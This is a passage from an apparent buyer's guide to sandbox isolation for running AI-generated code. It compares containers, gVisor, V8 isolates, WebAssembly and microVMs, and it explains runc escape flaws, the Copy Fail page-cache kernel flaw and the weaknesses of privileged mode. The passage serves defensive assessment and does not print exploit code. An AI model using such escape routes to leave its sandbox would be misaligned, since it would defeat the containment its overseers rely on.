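A quick way to judge a provider's answer is to ask whether a provider of ordinary containers on shared machines could truthfully give the same one. Such a provider could call its sandboxes isolated, promise each a fixed amount of memory and processor time, and hold a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's assessment of a company's security controls), so none of these distinguishes it from a provider of microVMs. It could not truthfully say that each sandbox starts its own kernel, and a customer who gets that answer can compare it with what they see inside the sandbox.

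A provider may reasonably want to share exact version numbers and filter lists only under a confidentiality agreement, because they can help an attacker. Refusing to say whether customers share a kernel is harder to justify, since E2B and Daytona both publish that information. If a provider won't answer questions 2 and 4, the customer should assess the service as if it were a container on a host shared with other customers.

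## Assessing containers that share the host's kernel

If a provider runs its sandboxes as containers, or won't say how it isolates them, the customer has to assess the shared kernel and the restrictions around each container. Code can escape if the restrictions are badly configured, or if there is a fault in the program that sets them up or the kernel that enforces them. The customer therefore needs to ask about the provider's settings, the version of its container software and the state of its kernel.

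### How a container starts

Docker is the best-known software for building and running containers, and Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. Both usually leave the actual start to a smaller program, the container runtime, and the most common runtime is runc. It normally runs with administrator rights on the host and works from an image, a package of files in layers. Starting a container involves roughly these steps:

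1. **Stacking the files.** Docker places a writable layer for the new container on top of the image's read-only layers. Containers that use the same read-only layer share one copy of it on the host, so a flaw that lets one container change that copy endangers the others.
2. **Creating namespaces and control groups.** runc gives the container its own view of processes, network and files, and limits its resources. A user namespace, which gives the container its own set of user accounts, is optional. Without one, the container's administrator account, called root, is the host's root account with fewer powers. If there is no limit on the number of processes, a script that keeps starting copies of itself can stall the host.
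3. **Mounting files.** runc attaches the stacked files, a few devices and a folder called /proc, through which the kernel reports information and accepts settings. It then hides the rest of the host's files. A careless operator may attach a host folder that the container shouldn't see, and a hostile image may try to swap files while runc is handling them.
4. **Covering sensitive kernel files.** Some files in /proc control the entire host, so runc hides them or makes them read-only. If it makes a mistake here, the container may be able to change the host's settings.
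5. **Dropping privileges.** Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, and runc removes most of them. It also attaches a label that tells AppArmor or SELinux, two systems of access rules in the kernel, how to restrict the container. A further flag prevents programs from gaining new privileges later. The configuration can leave out any of these protections.
6. **Applying the seccomp filter and handing over.** runc installs the filter and then replaces itself with the customer's program. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, a figure that Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed was still current in May 2026. Any permitted call that reaches a faulty part of the kernel may lead to an escape.

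Until the last step, a program with full rights on the host works with files that an attacker may have prepared. After that step, only the kernel protects the host from the attacker.

### What privileged mode removes

Docker's privileged mode switches off most of these protections. The container gets all capabilities and access to the host's devices, and Docker doesn't apply its default filter or AppArmor. Root in such a container can do much of what root on the host can, so an attacker may not need a software flaw to escape.

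Operators often use privileged mode to run Docker inside a container. JetBrains' *Sysbox Configuration*, written for a service that hosts development environments, explains that this needs extra permissions on the host and warns that privileged mode gives the program root access to the machine.

In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of Daytona used privileged mode. Daytona's runner, the service that starts sandboxes on each machine, had the setting written into its source code, so operators could not switch it off in the configuration. The researchers examined whether operators could add seven layers of hardening and found that privileged mode blocked four: the seccomp filter, AppArmor, user namespaces and the no-new-privileges flag.

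The runner also couldn't limit the number of processes, because it accepted limits for processors, memory, storage and graphics cards but had no field for processes. The researchers skipped SELinux because the test machine used AppArmor. The only remaining layer was the removal of capabilities, which applied only to the container's first process, since privileged mode would restore them for the program that ran afterwards. runc supports all seven layers, so the weakness came from Daytona's settings and not from containers as such.

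Daytona's *Open Source Deployment*, in a version from late May 2026, lists no runner setting that turns privileged mode off. It also says that the standard installation blocks network traffic between sandboxes by default but disables their resource limits because it runs Docker inside Docker. Like Daytona's documentation, the README for a release from the same month promised "a dedicated kernel" (Daytona, 2026). Newer releases may have dropped privileged mode, so an operator should inspect a sandbox started by the version it plans to use.

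The finding does not apply to Daytona's hosted service, which appears to start containers with Sysbox, a modified version of runc that puts every container in a user namespace. Docker, which includes Sysbox in its desktop product, says this lets even privileged containers run securely. The same line in Daytona's source code could therefore be much less dangerous with Sysbox than with runc.

A customer can check for privileged mode by reading two files in /proc about the process that runs its code. One shows the process's capabilities, whether it has a filter, and whether it can gain new privileges. The other shows which host accounts the container's accounts map to. In an example from Docker, root in an ordinary container maps to account 0, the host's root. With user namespaces, root maps to account 100000 in one container and 165536 in the next, and neither account has special rights. Full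 capabilities, no filter and account 0 together strongly suggest a privileged container. Inside a microVM the same readings are much less worrying, because that root account belongs to the guest's own kernel.

### Three faults in runc, and an older pattern

Careful settings don't help if runc applies them wrongly. On 5 November 2025, its developers released fixes for three flaws. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes the flaws for companies that use or distribute runc.

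| Vulnerability | What went wrong in runc | What an attacker could gain | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | It did not properly check what it was using to cover a sensitive kernel file | An escape or a crash of the host; in a weaker variant, only a view of hidden information | All known versions |
| CVE-2025-52565 | It made a similar mistake while setting up the container's console | An escape or a crash of the host | 1.0.0-rc3 onwards |
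| CVE-2025-52881 | It could write security labels and settings to the wrong kernel file | Removal of AppArmor or SELinux restrictions, a crash of the host, or an escape | All known versions |

In each case the attacker had to start a container with specially chosen mounts, for example by supplying a malicious image or a Dockerfile, the file of instructions Docker uses to build an image. The fixed versions of runc are 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Vendors on runc's security list had received the advisory on 16 October, and SecurityWeek reported that Red Hat and AWS issued their own notices.

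If a provider builds every sandbox image itself and lets nobody choose the mounts, a script inside a sandbox cannot exploit these flaws. But many services let customers build images. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, cites multi-tenant services where users define their own containers as an example of those at risk. It adds that an escape on Kubernetes could give the attacker control of every other container on the machine and possibly the whole cluster. A customer that never builds an image is therefore still exposed if others on the same machine can build their own.

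All three flaws have a CVSS score of 7.3, but that score is a poor guide to their severity in a hosted sandbox. Sarai explains that the scores are for runc itself, and that scores for Docker or Kubernetes would probably be much higher.

User namespaces would have prevented attacks through the first two flaws in the table, provided the host's root account was not available inside the container. The kernel lets only the host's root change the sensitive files. Running the container's program under an ordinary account has the same effect.

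CVE-2025-52881 is harder to contain because runc itself makes the harmful write. Neither AppArmor nor SELinux can stop the full attack, and a simpler version removes their restrictions from the container, which makes the other two flaws easier to exploit. A provider that listed AppArmor as its second line of defence in 2025 had less protection than it appeared to have. Running runc without root privileges blocks most of the harmful writes.

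The flaws also repeat a mistake from CVE-2019-19921, which let an attacker make runc write a container's security label to a dummy file, so that the label never took effect. The fix checked that the destination was a real kernel file but not that it was the right one. runc's developers had discussed this gap at conferences and were working on a fuller solution when others reported CVE-2025-52881. They then reviewed every place where runc writes to a file and found no further problems of this kind.

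Andronchik and Lokhmakov also connect the 2025 flaws to CVE-2023-27561 and CVE-2023-28642, and class 13 of runc's 16 published vulnerabilities as escapes. A high proportion is expected because runc builds the boundary, but the repetition suggests that more such flaws will turn up. Switching to another runtime wouldn't solve the problem, since crun and youki had similar flaws, according to Sarai. LXC, an older container project, doesn't count such flaws as security issues because it regards containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure.

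A provider should be able to say which runc version it uses and where it got the package. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Ubuntu considered the November fixes too intrusive to add to the runc package in its own archive. Daytona's standard self-hosted installation had the fixes because it took runc 1.3.5 from Docker's packages. Two providers that both run Ubuntu and install every available update could therefore have ended up with different protection.

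### Copy Fail: how a local flaw became a risk between tenants

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a Linux kernel flaw that could put containers at risk even when their settings and runtime were in order. It was in algif_aead, a part of the kernel that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions through a special kind of connection called an AF_ALG socket.

When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the contents in memory, in the page cache, so that the next reader doesn't have to wait for the disk. In 2017, developers changed the kernel's encryption code so that it could write its results over the input data. This accidentally let an attacker make the kernel use part of a cached file as scratch space and overwrite it. The disclosure notice, Openwall (2026), says that each attempt changed four bytes of the attacker's choice, in any file the attacker could read, and that repeated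 attempts could change more.

On a computer with one user, an attacker can use this to become root, for example by altering the cached copy of a program that checks passwords. The flaw's CVSS score of 7.8 is for that local attack. The flaw is more serious on hosts that run containers, because namespaces do not divide the page cache. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), an article from the team that disclosed the flaw, explains how this affects neighbouring containers.

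If two customers' containers build on the same Python image, the host stores the Python files once and both containers read the same cached copy, even if the customers' images have different names. Normally, a container that changes one of these files gets a private version in its writable layer. Copy Fail bypassed that step and altered the shared copy. The next container to load the altered file would run the attacker's code, which could then access that container's data and credentials.

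Im demonstrated this between two containers in Kubernetes, one of them hardened. In a second demonstration, an attack from inside a container gained root on the host, a machine in AWS's managed Kubernetes service. It succeeded because containers could read the host's copy of runc. After a serious flaw in 2019 (CVE-2019-5736), runc's developers had protected the program by making a fresh copy each time it ran. They later replaced the copies with a shared read-only version to save memory, and Copy Fail could alter that kind of file.

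An attacker had to be on the same host as the victim, and the victim had to read the altered file. Customers of a hosted sandbox usually can't choose their host. But many of them start from the provider's standard image, so an attacker who shared a host with another tenant would probably have had shared files to alter.

The attack also worked the same way each time, whereas attacks on the kernel often depend on exact timing or a particular kernel version. It left the files on disk unchanged, so scanners that check disks and images found nothing. Destroying the attacker's sandbox did not necessarily repair the damage, because an altered file stayed in memory until the kernel discarded it or the host removed the layer.

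### Affected kernels, and when the fixes came

The flaw affected Linux kernels from version 4.14, released in 2017. Vega's *Copy Fail* (2026), a security company's summary, names Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and SUSE among the affected distributions. According to vuln-reproduce-lab's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the fix first appeared in releases 6.19.12 and 6.18.22 of the newest kernel series, and in 6.12.85, 6.6.137, 6.1.170, 5.15.204 and 5.10.254 of the older ones. These version numbers come from a small third-party site, so a customer should check them against its provider's Linux distribution.

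| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Researchers report the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team |
| 1 April | Developers add the fix to the main version of the kernel |
| 29 April | The researchers disclose the flaw; kernel series older than 6.18 have no fixed release |
| 1 May | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited and sets a deadline of 15 May for repairs |
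| 27 May | Debian and RHEL 9 have fixes, but Ubuntu does not yet have one for its affected releases |

The first two dates come from gengstah's *CVE-2026-31431*, and the dates of the CISA listing come from vuln-reproduce-lab. sam (2026), a contributor to the security mailing list that carried the notice, reported the gap on disclosure day. Docker (2026) reported the position on 27 May. gengstah calls the disclosure coordinated, but Docker says the embargo broke before the distributions were ready. Either way, working attack code was public while many operators had no new kernel to install.

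Daytona reported that it had fixed its hosts within 12 hours of the disclosure. Since many distributions had no fixed kernel by then, it may have disabled the faulty module first and replaced the kernel later. That would have been a sensible emergency measure, but sam points out that it doesn't work on some common enterprise kernels because they have the code built in. When a provider claims to have reacted quickly, the customer should ask what it changed in that time and when the permanent fix followed.

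### Why the usual filters did not stop it

Docker's default seccomp filter allowed containers to create AF_ALG sockets, so a container with every default protection in place could still reach the faulty code. Docker first tried to close this route in version 29.4.2 of its engine by blocking these sockets in the filter. But Linux also has an older system call for creating sockets, which takes its details from memory that a seccomp filter can't read, so Docker could only allow or block that call entirely.

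Docker blocked the older system call for creating sockets, and many 32-bit programs lost their network connections. Docker 29.4.3 allowed the call again and added rules to AppArmor and SELinux instead. These rules take effect when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. On a host that runs neither AppArmor nor SELinux, an attacker can still use the older call until the operator installs a fixed kernel.

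Im lists a seccomp filter against AF_ALG as an effective defence, and Srnka recommends one for container platforms even after they have patched. Docker's experience shows that such a filter helps but leaves a gap unless it also covers the older call. Updating Docker would have done little for privileged containers, because they run without the default filter or AppArmor. Anyone self-hosting Daytona with the settings found in May would have had to fix the kernel or disable the module.

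Docker and E2B both published accounts of their exposure to the flaw. Docker said that the flaw did not compromise its infrastructure, and that users were safe with either a fixed kernel or version 29.4.3. Docker's article also explains that version 29.4.3 is enough without a fixed kernel only where AppArmor or SELinux is active. E2B said it was unaffected because it uses separate kernels and leaves the faulty module out of them.

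These are vendors' statements, and E2B's article also advertises its design over its competitors'. Still, the researchers who disclosed the flaw support the main technical argument. Im lists gVisor, Kata Containers and services that give each group of containers its own microVM as effective protection. Customers can partly check E2B's statement about its kernel build by running a program in the sandbox that requests an AF_ALG socket. If the request is refused, either the kernel lacks the feature or something blocks this route to it. A successful request is less informative, because a fixed kernel may still offer the feature safely.

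### When containers are good enough

Containers remain popular partly because they start quickly. Daytona, for example, promises in its README a running sandbox in under 90 milliseconds. This advantage has shrunk now that microVMs start almost as quickly.

The advantage in density is more durable. A container doesn't need memory for its own kernel, and a hundred containers built on one Python image can share a single cached copy of its files. Copy Fail exploited this sharing, so a provider that separated customers' files completely would lose some of the savings. Containers also run on almost any rented virtual machine, while microVMs need access to the processor's virtualization features.

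The need for graphics cards is often the deciding reason to use containers, as it is at Daytona and METR. The software that connects containers to graphics cards has also had flaws, which the section on shared hardware covers.

A well-configured container is adequate for one customer's low-risk code on machines reserved for that customer, because there are no hostile neighbours to attack it through the kernel. CNCF similarly says that the runc flaws pose much less risk to operators that use a controlled set of checked images. This reasoning is weaker when the code processes strangers' files or installs unchecked packages, and it does not hold when unknown tenants share the kernel.

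### What hardening adds

Providers can strengthen containers in several ways, and a customer can test each measure against the vulnerabilities above. The entries for Sysbox and separate virtual machines are partly inferred from how these technologies work.

| Measure | Against the runc flaws of 2025 | Against Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Stop CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565 | Limit what root in the container can do, but leave the page cache shared |
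| Tighter seccomp filter | Little help, because runc makes the mistakes while it is still setting up the container | Blocks the direct route to the faulty code, but not the older call unless it forbids that too |
| AppArmor or SELinux | Unreliable, because CVE-2025-52881 can bypass them | Stop it if their rules forbid AF_ALG sockets |
| Sysbox | Should help through user namespaces, but needs the relevant fixes itself | Leaves the page cache shared |
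| One virtual machine per customer | An escape reaches only that customer's containers | Other customers' containers have a different kernel and page cache |

**User namespaces** improve isolation the most for the effort involved. They map root in the container to an account with no rights on the host, which also limits the harm from many configuration mistakes. **Tighter filters** suit services with a narrow purpose. A sandbox that only runs Python calculations doesn't need AF_ALG sockets or most of the kernel's rarely used functions, but a general development environment will break more often as the filter allows fewer functions.

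**Sysbox** uses user namespaces and, according to the project, also hides information about the host, replaces parts of /proc with its own versions and prevents changes to the container's initial mounts. It can run Docker inside a container without privileged mode, which removes a common reason for using that mode. Docker says the effect on speed is very small except for programs that mount and unmount many file systems.

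Support for graphics cards under Sysbox varies. Kasm's *Sysbox Runtime* warns that users lose access to NVIDIA cards through NVIDIA's usual container software. *Sysbox*, from Lium, which rents out machines with graphics cards, says the cards work if the host has kernel 5.19 or newer. A customer that needs both Sysbox and graphics cards should test them together. Because Sysbox is derived from runc, the customer should also ask whether the provider's version contains the November 2025 runc fixes.

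**One virtual machine per customer** gives the most protection against hostile neighbours. The provider runs all of a customer's containers inside that customer's own virtual machine, so an attack on another customer would also have to break out of the virtual machine. Containers belonging to the same customer still share a kernel, so a malicious file from one of the customer's users could threaten the customer's other containers.

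Docker goes further in its own product for AI agents. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs*, each session gets its own microVM with a private copy of Docker inside, with "no path back to the host". That quoted claim is too strong, given the escapes from virtual machines in 2026, but the design prevents an attack that uses a kernel flaw like Copy Fail from spreading directly between sessions.

A provider that advertises that its containers run inside virtual machines should state in writing that no two customers ever use the same virtual machine, even one after the other.

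## Assessing gVisor and language-runtime isolation

Copy Fail endangered neighbouring containers because they shared a kernel. gVisor and language runtimes put other software between the guest and that kernel. In both cases, the customer needs to know how much of the host's kernel is still exposed to hostile code, and what an attacker gains from a flaw in that software.

gVisor comes as a container runtime called runsc, which a provider installs in place of runc. Docker and Kubernetes can then start the same images as before, so the change is easy to miss from inside. Besides the kernel version, customers can check the kernel log with the command `dmesg`. An ordinary container usually refuses the request, but gVisor prints invented start-up messages, beginning with "Starting gVisor".

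### A file read and a network send

When a model's script opens a file, the system call reaches the host's kernel, but gVisor prevents the kernel from carrying it out. Under gVisor's default method, systrap, the kernel interrupts the script with a signal that hands control to gVisor. Systrap redirects calls this way using seccomp, a feature that other sandboxes use to block them.

The call then goes to the **Sentry**, the part of gVisor that acts as the guest's kernel. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, which keeps separate tables of processes, memory and open files. The Sentry can handle a pipe between two programs in the sandbox or a file in /proc largely by itself. The sales figures are on the host's disk, and according to gVisor's 2024 documentation, the Sentry cannot open such files directly. The **Gofer**, a companion process with slightly more privileges, opens them for the Sentry, which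 then passes the contents to the script.

gVisor also has a faster mode, directfs, in which the Gofer gives the Sentry access to the container's folders and the Sentry opens the files itself. An attacker who controls the Sentry can do more in this mode, so the customer should ask whether the provider uses it.

If the script sends the figures to a website, the Sentry's own network code manages the connection and builds the packets. The host's network only carries them in and out, according to gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020). Traffic between programs in the same sandbox never reaches the host's network.

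The Sentry still relies on the host's kernel for some operations, such as making one process wait for another. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded the system calls that reached the host during two small jobs. Printing a line of text produced 33 different calls with gVisor and 57 with the ordinary container. A Python script that loaded two numerical libraries produced 41 with gVisor and 62 with the ordinary container.

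### What interception costs

Calls that take this detour are slower, and gVisor (2023), the announcement of systrap, lists interception among the design's most fundamental performance problems. gVisor's *Platform Guide* compares three methods:

| Method | How it intercepts calls | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| systrap | Through seccomp and a signal | The default since mid-2023; the better choice inside a virtual machine |
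| KVM | Through the processor's virtualization features | Fastest on a physical machine; usually slower than systrap inside a virtual one |
| ptrace | Through a Linux debugging feature | Runs almost anywhere, but is slow and no longer supported |

The guide ranks the methods without giving times. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted host calls, which gives some idea of the work involved. gVisor made about 13,000 for each run of the Python script, compared with about 9,000 in the container. These counts don't measure delay, and the researchers warn against comparing totals between types of sandbox.

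The delay depends on how many system calls the script makes. Adding up a million numbers in memory needs few and should run at nearly normal speed, while opening ten thousand small files needs many more. gVisor's developers acknowledge that the Go runtime also adds some overhead. A customer should time a typical job of its own, ideally in both a gVisor sandbox and a virtual machine from the same provider.

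Modal sells both gVisor and virtual-machine sandboxes. According to Modal's *VM Sandboxes*, gVisor was the default in June 2026, and customers had to request the virtual machine, an early test version open only to approved accounts. Customers should ask Modal whether that restriction still applies.

gVisor can start quickly, especially from a saved copy. In tests that its developers published in November 2026, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox took 939 milliseconds from a slow disk and 71 milliseconds when the host already had the copy in memory. The older version took about 5.1 seconds and 651 milliseconds, respectively.

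### What an attacker has to break

An attacker in the guest normally has to take over the Sentry first. This is harder than attacking a kernel written in C, because Go prevents many of the memory errors that kernel exploits rely on. The Sentry can still contain logic errors, such as a wrong permission check.

An attacker who controls the Sentry controls everything in that sandbox, including any other containers that share it. To reach the host, the attacker still needs a flaw in the host's kernel that can be exploited with the Sentry's remaining permissions. The Sentry's seccomp filter allows 84 system calls, which normally don't include those for starting programs or opening network connections. Programs in the guest can still do both because the Sentry implements these functions itself.

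Andronchik and Lokhmakov also listed 14 kernel features that past attacks had used and checked how many they could reach from each sandbox. They reached five from gVisor, seven from E2B's Firecracker sandbox and eleven from the container. For example, gVisor did not offer io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing data that has had a series of serious flaws. These scores do not prove that gVisor is stronger than Firecracker, since a feature reached inside a microVM may belong to the guest's kernel rather than the host's.

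The provider's configuration affects what an attacker gains by compromising the Sentry. gVisor's introduction for researchers says that the Sentry runs in its own user namespace with minimal capabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry had reduced capabilities in the installation they tested, but that its root account was the host's root account. They also found that runsc discards any AppArmor profile the operator assigns to it. A provider that lists AppArmor among the protections around gVisor should therefore explain how it applies the profile.

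### gVisor's own vulnerabilities

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three gVisor CVEs in the two years to May 2026, and none of them allowed an escape.

Two of the flaws leaked information through gVisor's network code. CVE-2024-10026, caused by weak hashing and secrets that were too short, let a remote attacker calculate a local IP address and an identifier that stayed the same until the next restart, which could help track a machine. CVE-2024-10603 let an outside attacker predict port numbers and some other packet values. Neither flaw gave the attacker control of the sandbox or the host.

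**CVE-2025-2713** was a file-permission flaw in runsc. The process started with rights close to root's and kept them until it first created another process, so an unprivileged user could reach restricted files. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class the flaw as internal to the sandbox, and Mondoo's *CVE 2025 2713* gives it a score of 6.8. It matters most to customers who put several of their own users in one sandbox. Akaoma's *CVE-2025-2713 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) gives its publication date as 28 March 2025.

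The count excludes two older flaws. **CVE-2023-7258**, an error in how gVisor tracked mounted file systems, let an attacker with root rights and permission to mount volumes crash the sandbox. It appeared on 15 May 2024, five days before the two-year period began, according to Akaoma's *CVE-2023-7258 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024). **CVE-2018-16359** is the only escape-class flaw in gVisor's record up to May 2026. A gap in an early seccomp filter let an attacker rename files on the host, and the developers fixed it in August 2018.

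gVisor's developers usually fix flaws before they disclose them, so a build from after March 2025 should contain all these fixes. The project also fuzzes its code continuously, which makes the short list more reassuring than libkrun's empty one. Customers should look for newer entries in the official CVE records, because the aggregator OSV.dev returned nothing for gVisor when Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched it.

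### Which kernel flaws gVisor stops

gVisor protects best against flaws in parts of Linux that it replaces or leaves out. Copy Fail and CVE-2024-50264, both described earlier, mostly do not affect it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov say the same of CVE-2025-21756, another memory error in the code for connections between virtual machines and their hosts, which could also let a local program gain higher privileges and scored 7.8.

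An older vulnerability, CVE-2020-14386, shows how this separation protects the host. It was a memory error in the Linux code for raw network packets, and kernel developers fixed it in September 2020. An attacker in a container that was allowed to create such packets, as Docker containers are by default, could gain root on the host. The attack used the loopback interface, a network connection from a machine to itself. Under gVisor, the Sentry provides that interface, so the packets stayed in the sandbox. Even if the Sentry had contained the same mistake, the attacker would have compromised only the Sentry. Google's managed Kubernetes service also removed the permission from gVisor sandboxes unless the customer had asked for it.

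gVisor offers much less protection if the flaw is in kernel code that the Sentry itself has to use, such as the code that makes processes wait. The interception method matters here as well, because systrap and KVM rely on different parts of the host's kernel. Side channels in the processor remain open, and a flaw in the software that starts containers could make it start one without gVisor.

Graphics cards are another exception. gVisor generally does not support special hardware, but it does support NVIDIA's cards. NVIDIA's driver runs in the host's kernel and gVisor cannot replace it, so the Sentry passes the guest's permitted requests to the driver. A malicious program can therefore attack a flaw in how the driver handles those requests without first taking over the Sentry. Modal offers more than ten types of graphics card in its sandboxes. A customer that uses a graphics card with gVisor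 should ask how quickly the provider updates both the driver and gVisor.

### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

All gVisor sandboxes on a machine depend on one host kernel, which critics object to. A microVM adds a hardware boundary but also depends on the host's kernel, as PwnEscape showed. The host's kernel needs patching with either design, so the customer has to compare which parts of it each design exposes.

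**The Sentry is also a large reimplementation of the Linux kernel interface, which is hard to get right.** Go reduces the risk of memory errors, but every added feature brings more code that hostile programs can call. In September 2026 the developers added support for systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, which required several major new kernel interfaces. Customers who only run short Python scripts gain little from these interfaces, but their sandboxes may still include the code.

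**Some programs do not work in gVisor.** A guest cannot mount a disk formatted with ext4, the usual Linux file system, and gVisor supports only part of iptables, Linux's traditional firewall. gVisor also cannot enforce separate memory or processor limits for programs in the same sandbox, although the provider can limit the sandbox as a whole. gVisor's developers say problems are rare. They list AI agents known to work, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, but describe the list as a best effort, not a guarantee.

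Better evidence comes from the Chinese internet company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tests:

| Tests | Number | Passed in containers | Passed in gVisor before fixes | Passed in gVisor after fixes |
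|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

After the fixes, the overall difference between gVisor and the container baseline is too small to matter. The same tests did not necessarily pass in both, however, and two of the 89 tests in terminal-bench2 still failed only under gVisor. The low scores for Multi-SWE-RL come mainly from Tencent's own test software, which Tencent was still adapting. The article appeared on gVisor's blog and describes a system its writers had already chosen, but the container baseline makes it much more informative than a list of programs that work.

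Some of the failures were real faults in gVisor. A bug in one system call made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Another test failed because gVisor lacked a system call for copying data between files. More than ten of Tencent's fixes are now part of gVisor, but customers benefit only if their provider runs a recent version.

Other failures in gVisor came from problems that already existed in the job. A test of the Thunderbird email app for Android often failed because one part of the build deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The test also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls had made the timing problem more frequent, and running the two steps separately fixed it. Customers who see a failure in gVisor should repeat the job in an ordinary container before attributing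 it to the sandbox.

Supporters accept gVisor's slower system calls in return for its other advantages. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* points out that a sandbox has no guest kernel to boot, takes memory from the host only when needed, and returns it afterwards. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside cheap, ordinary virtual machines. Some clouds let customers run one virtual machine inside another, so Tan and colleagues overstate the case when they say that microVMs must run on physical machines. But nesting isn't available everywhere and can be slow.

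### V8 isolates: many tenants in one process

A language runtime can restrict a program further by giving it no access to an operating system. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, and an **isolate** is one running copy of its environment, with its own memory for the program's data. Cloudflare's Worker Loader uses isolates to run code that an application, or an AI model behind it, has just generated.

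JavaScript by itself can calculate, but it cannot open a file or contact a website. The provider adds functions for whatever it wants to allow. To request a web page, a script in an isolate calls the provider's function, which checks the request and then makes the connection. If the provider supplies no function for reading files, the script has no normal way to read one.

Providers put many tenants' isolates in one process to save time and memory. A new isolate can start in a few milliseconds because the engine is already running and the isolate doesn't need its own kernel or process. This makes it practical to start one for a single short request, even if the customer's next request arrives an hour later.

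The disadvantage is that V8 itself has to keep the tenants apart. It translates JavaScript into machine code as the program runs, and a mistake in this translation can let a script read or change memory outside its isolate. If another tenant's isolate is in the same process, the attacker may reach that tenant's data without exploiting a flaw in the host's kernel.

Cloudflare has described several extra defences for Workers, the service on which Worker Loader is built. Namespaces and a seccomp filter restrict the whole process, so an attacker who breaks out of V8 still can't freely use the host's files or network. Cloudflare can also move a suspicious program into its own process. A script's clock doesn't advance while the script is calculating, which makes it harder to measure the tiny delays that side channels depend on. A customer should confirm that these defences apply to code loaded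 through Worker Loader, and ask how soon Cloudflare installs V8's security fixes.

The popular library vm2 runs untrusted JavaScript inside a Node.js application rather than in a separate isolate. Node.js lets JavaScript programs use files and networks, so vm2 gives the untrusted code an imitation of the normal environment and tries to block access to the real one. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a flaw in how vm2 loaded additional modules. Sandboxed code could gain the application's own privileges if the developer had allowed outside modules with settings copied from vm2's published example.

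The flaw affected version 3.11.6 and earlier with that option enabled, and was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Version 3.11.7 blocks the reported attack, but careless settings can still be dangerous. vm2 has had many escapes, and GitLab advises against using it for truly untrusted code. A provider that advertises a "JavaScript sandbox" should therefore be able to name the engine or library it uses and say what would stop an attacker who broke out of it.

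### WebAssembly, and the limits of short functions

**WebAssembly** is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. The runtime gives each program its own block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing elsewhere. As in a V8 isolate, the program can affect the outside world only through functions that the provider supplies. A service might let it only read one input file and write one result. The customer still has to trust the runtime's translation into machine code and every function the provider supplies.

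Both approaches suit small jobs with clear inputs and outputs, such as checking a form, converting dates or combining the results of several web requests. If a model writes a thirty-line JavaScript function for one of these jobs, an isolate may be the cheapest sandbox and also expose the least of the host.

A coding agent usually needs a Linux system, because fixing a bug may involve downloading a repository, installing a compiler, starting a database and running a test suite. Docker rejected WebAssembly for its own agent sandboxes because an agent cannot install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands there. If the provider adds the files, programs and network access these jobs need, it also adds code for an attacker to exploit.

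A customer whose tasks fit into short functions can use an isolate or WebAssembly at the "low" level without much concern. At the "elevated" level, the provider should also put a tight filter around the process and limit the code to a short list of functions it may call. At the "hostile" level, unknown tenants should not share a process, and the customer should ask for a microVM or gVisor around each tenant's runtime.

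## Assessing microVMs and the host beneath them

An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail inside a microVM takes over only the guest's kernel and needs another flaw to reach the host. In 2026, researchers found such flaws in VMMs, in a tool that starts them, and in the host's kernel. Some affected default installations and others only unusual settings, so customers have to know what each part does before they can judge a provider's exposure.

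### How a microVM runs

Firecracker runs as an ordinary process on the host. To start a sandbox, it uses KVM to create a virtual machine, sets aside some of its own memory for the guest and loads a Linux kernel into that memory. It also starts a thread for each of the guest's processors. These threads use KVM to run the guest's code on the real processor at close to full speed, in a special mode that lets the guest's kernel control the guest's programs but not the host.

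The processor keeps guests' memory apart by translating every address twice. The guest's kernel manages the first translation, which maps a program's addresses to the guest's apparent physical memory. KVM manages the second, which maps that memory to real locations on the host. KVM's table for each guest lists only that guest's memory, so the guest cannot address a neighbour's memory. A mistake in how KVM handles the table can undo this protection, as two of the flaws described below did.

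When the model's script makes a system call, the guest's kernel answers it, usually without involving the host. Little of the guest's activity reached the host in the two small jobs that Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran in every product. Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of host system call whether the guest printed a line of text or loaded two numerical libraries, and the total rose only from about 157 to 167 calls per run.

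The host becomes involved when the guest uses a device. To save a file, the guest's kernel writes a request into a queue, an area of memory that the VMM can also read, and signals the VMM. The VMM reads the request, checks it and changes the file on the host that serves as the guest's disk. Most VMMs use a standard called virtio for these queues. The guest chooses everything in the request, including lengths and memory addresses, so a missing check may let the guest corrupt the VMM's memory.

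Network packets go further into the host. Firecracker passes them to a TAP device, a virtual network connection in the host's kernel, and the kernel then processes them much like any other traffic. A guest can therefore feed data to a large part of the host's kernel without exploiting a flaw in Firecracker, and Firecracker's small size doesn't reduce the amount of kernel code exposed this way.

### The jailer

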